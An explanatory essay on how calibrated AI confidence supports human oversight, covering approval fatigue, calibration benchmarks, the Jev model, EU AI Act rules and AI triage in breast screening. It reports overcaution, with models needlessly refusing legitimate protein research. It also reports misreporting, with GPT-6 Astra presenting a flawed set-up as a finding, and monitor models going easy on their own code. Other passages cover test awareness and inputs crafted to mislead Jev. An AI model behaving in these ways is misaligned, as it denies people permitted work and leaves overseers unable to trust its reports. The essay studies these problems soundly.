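An AI agent that asks for permission before each action it takes on a computer resembles a model with low confidence in everything it does, because it asks about safe and dangerous actions alike. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

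Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and those with long sessions may have differed from the others. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the low early rate suggests that approval requests provided little protection even before testers grew tired.

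An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It reviews each action and interrupts the user only in some cases, whereas asking permission for every action leaves the user to sort out which ones need attention. Anthropic reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who adopted this mode completed about 25% more code changes. Faster teams may have been more likely to adopt it, but the figure is consistent with the idea that waiting for approvals slows work down.

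About 62% of users had already got around the requests by turning off permission checks or telling the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off. As in Guam, some people got no warning because the system had warned too often.

### Needless refusals

A model can also be so cautious that it gives no answer. Models usually refuse because an answer might be dangerous, not because it might be wrong. But for an overseer with a legitimate task, a refusal, like a compulsory check, means someone else has to do the work. Recalibration can't help, because there is no answer to accept.

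*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 research requests about proteins. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task applied to different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

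More refusals didn't mean better judgement. The researchers measured judgement with Youden's J, the share of high-risk requests a model refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It refused more harmless requests but was no better at detecting high-risk ones.

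Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can stop a whole automated research project. If a model needlessly refused 5% of steps at random, it would complete only about 60% of ten-step projects. They also cite a test by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

Some systems pass the question to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards sent certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so users who had chosen Fable 5 got the weaker model's answers to those requests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the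 company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these cautious interventions.

Developers sometimes accept needless refusals deliberately. Anthropic gave the later Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was better at cyberattacks, and expected its filters to block some harmless requests. That is a reasonable choice if a single missed attack could do great harm. Anthropic reports that in coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. But a model that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can be safe with fewer needless refusals.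 According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests safely at a high rate and still had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

### When it makes sense to err low

The case for underconfidence is strongest when errors are severe or irreversible. We can test this by comparing two models whose confidence is wrong by eight percentage points. One states 90% confidence and is right 98% of the time, and the other states 98% and is right 90% of the time. As before, the overseer checks perfectly at a cost of 0.5.

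| Penalty β | Threshold | Loss from underconfidence | Loss from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 97.5% | 0.10 | 1.50 |

Underconfidence causes larger losses than overconfidence until β reaches about 7.3. Above that, overconfidence is worse, and the difference grows quickly. With a perfect checker, a needless check wastes at most the effort of checking, whereas the loss from accepting a wrong answer can be as large as the harm the error does. The overconfident model stops causing losses only when β passes 24, because the overseer then checks even answers with 98% confidence.

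Caution also makes more sense when each check loses the overseer little. With β = 9, reducing that loss from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise the threshold to 99.5%, and the overseer should check all of W's answers even if W's confidence were accurate. Warning systems can benefit from a similar bias. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation, an alarm with four false alarms for every missed event improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses appeared harmful.

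Both arguments depend on the checks being good. If the overseer is less reliable than the model, severe errors become a reason to accept more of the model's answers, as with the overseer who was 95% accurate. And a check that takes little effort on its own can still do harm if people face hundreds of them and get into the habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic currently recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but not every command.

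A model can compensate for overseers' excessive trust by understating its confidence only if the developer knows how much people overreact, and at which confidence levels. In *Learning to Trust*, people initially treated 50% confidence as about 65% but read 90% almost correctly, so there was little error to correct by lowering 90% to 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants instead used good advice too little. Cautious probabilities did improve novices' own calibration in the blood-cell study, but that was a benefit for training.

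A single understated confidence figure also can't suit overseers who face different penalties for errors. An overseer who faces severe penalties can get the same protection from a calibrated model by setting a higher confidence threshold, without making the model less useful to everyone else.

Real doubt about a model's accuracy, by contrast, should be reflected in the stated confidence. Suppose a developer can't tell whether a new kind of answer is right 90% or 98% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. The calibrated figure is then 94%, which is below the threshold when β = 9, so the overseer would check the answers until it was clear from the record which rate was correct.

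## Measurements of current models: does strength come at the price of calibration?

An overseer has to choose between accuracy and calibration only if the more accurate models available are worse calibrated. Published measurements suggest that they usually aren't. Accuracy, calibration and discrimination tend to improve together from one model to the next, although even very strong models can be badly overconfident on the hardest tasks.

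### How the three properties move together

Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, on CosmosQA, a reading test with six answer choices per question. The correlation between a variant's accuracy and the AUC of its confidence was 0.84, so accuracy accounted for about 70% of the variation in AUC. The exceptions included three Llama variants with low accuracy and a high AUC. Many of the variants were closely related, so they amount to fewer than 102 independent cases. Li and Steyvers took the confidence scores from the models' internal probabilities, which most overseers never see.

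*ConfidenceBench* tested the written confidence of 15 newer models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. The questions were divided equally among four types: physical puzzles, calculations, requests for exact words from well-known texts, and practically unanswerable questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The table shows ten of the models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

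| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
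| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.79, so the more accurate models were generally better calibrated. The correlation is still −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the extreme case. Within each family and generation, the larger model had the better Brier score, though that score also depends on accuracy.

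Some pairs of models do involve a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, was four percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 but had a much lower ECE. An overseer with a record of past answers could remove much of the difference in ECE by recalibrating Opus 4.5.

The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the choice between Model S and Model W. Gemini's accuracy was almost seven percentage points higher, but their Brier scores were equal. By a rough calculation from the published scores, Opus 4.6's confidence removed at least 46% of the uncertainty about which of its answers were right, and Gemini's removed at least 33%. Because these are minimums, the true gap could be smaller. Gemini's confidence was still informative, unlike Model S's. Flash-Lite was most like Model S in this respect, since its confidence had little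 relation to its accuracy, but it was also the least accurate of the 15 models.

The mix of questions probably inflates the models' measured discrimination. A model can recognise that it doesn't know the colour of a kiosk and state 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Most overseers' cases include fewer questions that the model so obviously can't answer.

*ConfidenceBench* also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and developers' own documents don't supply the missing measurements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

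Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview counts not guessing when confidence is low as part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card. The model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. These results are more evidence that strength and self-knowledge can improve together, but an overseer can't learn from them how often the model is right when it states 80% confidence.

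### How training can damage confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that this later training harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. OpenAI documented the effect in its GPT-4 report. A model can therefore lose calibration as its developer improves it, even though the strongest finished models tend to be better calibrated than weaker ones.

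Preference training teaches a model to give answers that human raters like, and raters may like confidence for its own sake. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people found high-confidence advice more useful than advice whose confidence matched its correctness. If raters react the same way, a model will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. Preference training can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

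The chat format itself affects models' confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when it came from a user.

Grading is another cause. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose any. On 100 four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random will score 25 points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards confident guessing and so encourages hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model could guess and also state 25% confidence, but a benchmark that doesn't record confidence can't reward it for doing so.

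### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model in advance how sure it should be before it answers. If the confidence target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than the target t, so a model that estimates p accurately scores best by answering when p is above t and abstaining otherwise. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

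The table shows how Model S and Model W would score on 1,000 questions if each answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded the target.

| Target | Penalty | Model S | Model W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 800 | 600 |
| 75% | 3 | 600 | 552 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 480 |

Model S, the stronger model, answers every question at all three targets. Model W, the weaker one, answers every question at 50%, but at the higher targets it gives only its 600 confident answers. S scores better up to a target of about 78%, and W scores better at 90%. Ordinary grading would show only that S got 900 right and W got 800.

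The target works much like an overseer's acceptance threshold, so scores at several targets would help overseers choose a model that suits their own threshold. However, the score depends only on whether the model answers, so with a target of 90%, it makes no difference whether the model would have stated 91% or 99% confidence.

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still described current training and evaluation as rewarding confident guesses. They recommend publishing a calibration score beside every accuracy score, which they consider compatible with Kalai and colleagues' idea. *ConfidenceBench* penalises confident errors differently, using the Brier score and treating a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This requires no fixed target, and the score depends on the exact confidence a model states. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* similarly discourages confident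 errors during training by adding the Brier score to the reward for correctness.

### Jev, a model sold on its confidence

On 15 September 2026 TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev. A program sends Jev a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The program can then act on an answer if its probability is high, and otherwise send the question to a person or a stronger model.

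TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but hasn't published the reward, the training data or the design of its model, Jev. The company's launch post promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with all answers, as quoted in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), but gives no calibration figures. The post compares Jev's answers with the predictions of larger models, which measures agreement with those models, not how often Jev is right. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), TypeSafe's documentation calls the probabilities "optimized against outcomes".

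Independent researchers tested Jev within days. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on Jev and similar systems, and finds that Jev's clearest advantages are speed and cost. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study of text annotation, Jev did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, but cost about 1/44 as much. On JudgeBench, a difficult test of choosing the better of two answers, Jev was 14.6 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

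Jev is an example of a weaker model that a company markets on its confidence, but its confidence isn't consistently better calibrated than that of stronger models. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev's confidence was better calibrated than the written confidence of most language models, but worse than that of the best three. After a simple recalibration, some cheap language models were also better calibrated than Jev.

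Whether Jev is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the task. In Rafe and Das's study of police reports on car crashes, Jev was underconfident, with probabilities too close to the middle of the range. Recalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. On Islam's banking messages, Jev was overconfident, with an average confidence of 88.1% and an accuracy of 79.5%. When another tester asked it to predict 400 rolls of a fair die, Jev chose the same face every time with an average confidence of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. Few people would use Jev to predict dice, but the test shows that it can report high confidence about random outcomes.

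Islam's results nevertheless resemble Model W. Jev had to choose which of 77 topics each message concerned. It gave 41% of its answers with full confidence, and 97.5% of those were right. Answers with 60 to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. If the company wanted 95% of the accepted answers to be right, it could accept Jev's answers to 58 to 60% of messages without human review, and about 57% of the remaining answers would be right. Model W is 98% accurate on 60% of cases and 53% accurate on the rest.

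With a penalty of β = 4 and the same assumptions about checking as before, those Jev answers would be worth about 0.65 per case, compared with 0.50 for checking everything and 0.74 for Model W. Islam works for a software company and tested only one dataset, but the calculation shows that a real model can come fairly close to W on a suitable task. It doesn't show that a stronger model with informative confidence would be less useful.

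To get this benefit, an overseer has to use checked answers to set the cut-off instead of taking Jev's figures literally. Islam found that 50 checked answers reduced the typical ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, while 400 reduced it only to 0.058. The errors in 6.2% of messages couldn't be fixed this way or by using Jev's second choice, because Jev had given the right topic a probability of zero.

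Several studies in Tang and Zheng's review used Jev to decide which cases to pass to a stronger model. In one, this arrangement scored 92.5 on a judging test at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1. In annotation, similar arrangements matched the stronger model at 27 to 56% of its cost. An overseer on a tight budget might choose Jev for these savings rather than for better calibration.

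The second model helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. In a study of judging answers against written criteria, other language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors. Jev's confidence also only weakly predicted its errors on the graded criteria, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.70 on most sets and no better than chance on one. Tang and Zheng caution that all of this evidence dates from the first nine days after the release.

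### Agents that judge their own work

An AI agent may work for hours or days on one task, so its overseer would want to know beforehand whether it will succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success. They asked it to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It stated a probability for each, then worked on the problems for almost three weeks.

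The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, and the proofs passed a computer check. Its stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

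The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but its success rate was 10%, for an ECE of 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time or the score of about 0.09 from always stating 10%. Solving nine research problems is a considerable achievement, so a very capable model can also be extremely overconfident at the limit of its ability. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a complete proof.

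The model's confidence estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to choose which problem the model should try first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The AUC is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, some of them related. The model may also have inflated its estimates because it was asked for 100 problems that it had at least even odds of solving.

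*Beyond Calibration* found that, in most subjects, confidence stated after an answer was better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though the improvement was small for recalling facts. According to the paper, confidence stated in advance is too unreliable on its own for deciding which model should handle a question. But if an overseer waits until the model has answered, the attempt has already used time and compute.

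Agents can also misjudge finished work. The research organisation Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do and grades them by the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An overseer who read only the conclusion would have mistaken a flaw in the set-up for a result.

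*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An overseer who asked such a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's could therefore get the worse one.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own text above other text that human readers consider equally good. Greater strength may not remove this bias. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judgement suffers more when their own answer is wrong.

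A standard test can also miss the problem. In *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, models judged whether computer code was correct. Their AUC was 0.99 on a fixed set of code from elsewhere but 0.89 on code they had just written. Models were less biased when they judged another model's work, which suggests that an overseer should get a second opinion from a different model. Qazi and colleagues used three different models in this way to rate ChatGPT's medical advice.

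### What the measurements can miss

A calibration figure applies to the conditions of the test. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, researchers added text to Jev's input that didn't change the right answer. Neutral additions reversed 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions, but additions designed to mislead it reversed 61.4%. In most of the reversed decisions, Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 70%. If a model's inputs come from people with something to gain, such as loan applicants, its overseer can't assume that high confidence will still indicate a correct answer.

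A confidence threshold can also become unsafe as the data gradually changes. Based on an experiment with changing data, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends retesting the threshold in every period in which the change makes the model worse.

Even on the same material, a model's calibration can depend on how someone asks for its confidence. In one study, Jev was much better calibrated when researchers asked about each option separately than when they asked it to choose among them. *ConfidenceBench* tells models that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among four options. Few ordinary users give such instructions, so the confidence a chatbot expresses in ordinary use may be less well calibrated than its benchmark score suggests.

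Many tasks also have no single right answer against which to check a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider measuring calibration in open-ended writing an unsolved problem, because neither "right" nor "confidence" has a settled meaning there. In Epoch AI's tests in October, the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues say that a person who submitted any of that work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. If an agent had stated 65% confidence in its report, the figure would look accurate as the share of criteria met but far too high as the chance that the report was acceptable. The overseer therefore has to decide what counts as success before asking for a probability.

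Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and says readers should consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being tested. It also covers cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures test awareness in 12 models from seven developers.

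If a test penalised overconfidence, a model that recognised the test might state lower confidence there than in ordinary use. Neither *ConfidenceBench* nor Khaitan and colleagues' study examines this possibility. Overseers could detect such a difference by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy in their own work, as long as they can establish which answers were right.

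## What rules and deployment tests should ask for

Someone choosing between Model S and Model W would need to know how often each is right at each level of confidence. Few current rules require developers to supply that information. The main European requirements cover accuracy and human oversight but don't mention calibration.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

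The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. A provider could therefore declare a Brier score or an AUC, but could probably also comply by declaring only the share of right answers. A buyer would then see 90% for Model S and 80% for Model W, but wouldn't see W's advantage.

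The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to include information that helps deployers interpret the output, known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. If a system displays "95%", deployers can hardly interpret it without knowing how often such answers are right. A regulator could use that argument to demand calibration data, although the article doesn't mention calibration or discrimination.

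The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require a test of whether they catch errors, and awareness may not be enough. In Skitka's experiment, telling students during training that they must check made no significant difference. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard the awareness duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

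In one case, the law sets a minimum amount of checking. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The deployer can't skip these checks when the system is confident, however well calibrated it is.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of such products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes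 significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay was partly because technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. The standards or the guidelines could still include an instruction for providers to report how informative a system's confidence is.

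American and British guidance on medical AI gives more weight to the people who use the AI. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation, and another is to monitor models after deployment. The principles aren't binding and include no calibration requirement. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting research on clinical prediction models, recommends that papers cover both calibration and discrimination, but it doesn't govern which models hospitals may use.

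| Document | Accuracy | Calibration and discrimination | The human-AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Provider must declare it | Not mentioned | Design must allow oversight; no team test |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Test in clinically relevant conditions | No specific requirement | Focus on team performance |
| TRIPOD+AI | Report model performance | Report both | No team test |

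### A risk score that decides how many people look

Breast screening shows what a model's score can do in practice. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). That takes a lot of scarce expertise. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall may reach 40% by 2028.

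The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It focuses mainly on interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and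 the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion*.

| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If every woman in the control group had two readings, women in the AI group averaged about 1.1, so about one in nine had a second reading.

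Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better. The AI arrangement did find significantly more cancers at screening. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

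MASAI's rule relies on discrimination between women with and without cancer. It needs only a score that puts most cancers in the top group, so nobody had to read a 10 as a particular probability. This is not quite the same as separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the scores. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it also doesn't show whether a weaker model with a better score would have done as well.

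Other programmes keep both readers and add the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Both radiologists still have to read every scan, but the AI can't influence them before they form their own opinions.

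### CoDoC: software that chooses between an AI and a doctor

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested an arrangement in which the AI would decide some cases alone. A program called CoDoC takes an existing diagnostic AI's score for a scan and, without using the AI's internal workings, either accepts its verdict or passes the scan to clinicians.

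CoDoC learns this choice from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better, given how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms. It smooths these estimates so a few unusual cases don't determine the rule. The AI's scores don't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC works out from those cases what each score means.

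The researchers simulated the use of CoDoC on old records. The table shows its results for breast screening in the UK, where two readers and sometimes an arbitrator judge each scan, and at a US centre with one reader per scan.

| Measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK sensitivity | 67.6% | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| UK specificity | 96.1% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| US sensitivity | 96.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
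| US specificity | 84.5% | 70.0% | 90.9% |

Among the 25,856 British women, CoDoC would have reduced recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. At the US centre, the AI was clearly worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet CoDoC would have halved human readings and greatly reduced false alarms. A weak model can therefore be useful if its score shows which cases it can handle. But the US test set contained only about 30 cancers, so its sensitivity figures are imprecise.

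The researchers also tested five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. When CoDoC passed some cases to radiologists, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, but the two strongest didn't benefit. Even when the researchers let a more flexible version of CoDoC learn its rule from the test cases themselves, which would normally give it an unfair advantage, they found almost no room to improve those two.

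In the published figures, the fifth manufacturer's system, working alone, had 92.8% sensitivity and 69.1% specificity. Even with radiologists taking some of their cases, the three weaker systems had lower sensitivity (89.2% to 90.5%) and lower specificity (64.2% to 68.3%). Some of these gaps are small, but they suggest that deferral doesn't always make up for a weaker model.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting of the CoDoC research as hypothetical. The radiologists in the old records didn't know which scans the AI would have sent them, and they might have read a scan differently if they had known it reached them because the AI was unsure. CoDoC's results therefore show what the scores make possible, while MASAI shows what happened when radiologists worked with an AI's scores.

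### Accuracy, calibration or the team

Rules and buyers could reasonably put accuracy first. If a model avoids an error, nobody has to catch it, and a developer or user can often repair poor calibration with a few hundred checked answers. The tuberculosis results support this view. But recalibration wouldn't make Model S's constant confidence informative. A buyer should test any other source of warnings, such as other models' ratings, before relying on it.

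The argument for putting calibration first is that an overseer looking at one answer can act only on what they can see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's proposal to publish calibration scores fits this view. But a developer could easily satisfy a rule that required only low calibration error by attaching the model's average accuracy to every answer as its confidence. Even informative confidence may have no effect if people ignore it, as the trivia teams mostly did.

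*Augmentation or erosion* argues that how well clinicians and AI perform together matters most, and that researchers should directly measure clinicians' performance with and without AI. In the trial where GPT-4 failed to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A buyer who knew only the model's score would have expected a much larger benefit.

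Team tests take time, and models can change before the results are published. MASAI, which used version 1.7 of the software, began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* has since compared that version with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read falls from 12.9% to 6.5%. The update looks like an improvement, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

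Team performance is the right goal, because it determines what happens to the people affected by the decisions. But it is too slow to measure for every new version. A practical rule would require a team test before first use and after major changes, and a simpler declaration for every version.

That declaration could be a table showing the number of answers at each confidence level and the share that were right, like the table that introduced Models S and W. Any buyer can use it to work out accuracy, calibration, discrimination and the payoff at their own threshold. Article 15 already requires providers to declare metrics, so a standard could specify such a table without a change in the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act, says that providers should communicate performance information without "misunderstandings or misleading statements".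 The table would serve that aim better than a single percentage.

### A procedure for choosing between two models

Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide small claims and has to choose between S and W. It should begin by settling who will act on the answers and what mistakes and checks cost. Say that a right decision is worth £20 to the insurer, a wrong one loses £80, and a check takes £10 of staff time. In the terms of the decision model, β is 4 and λ is 0.5. Staff decide 96% of the claims they check correctly, so the acceptance threshold is

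0.96 − 0.5/(1 + 4) = 86%

The insurer should then recalibrate both models on its own past claims and test them on claims it didn't use for recalibration. Published results may not carry over to a new setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined earlier studies and found an average AUC of about 0.89, but its 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.73 to 0.96. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose AUC was only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

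The number of local cases needed depends on the threshold. If the insurer checks 29 randomly chosen answers given at one confidence level and all are right, it can be 95% sure that the success rate at that level is above 90%. For a rate above 99%, it would need to check 299 answers and find them all right. High-stakes uses therefore need more local data as well as more accurate answers.

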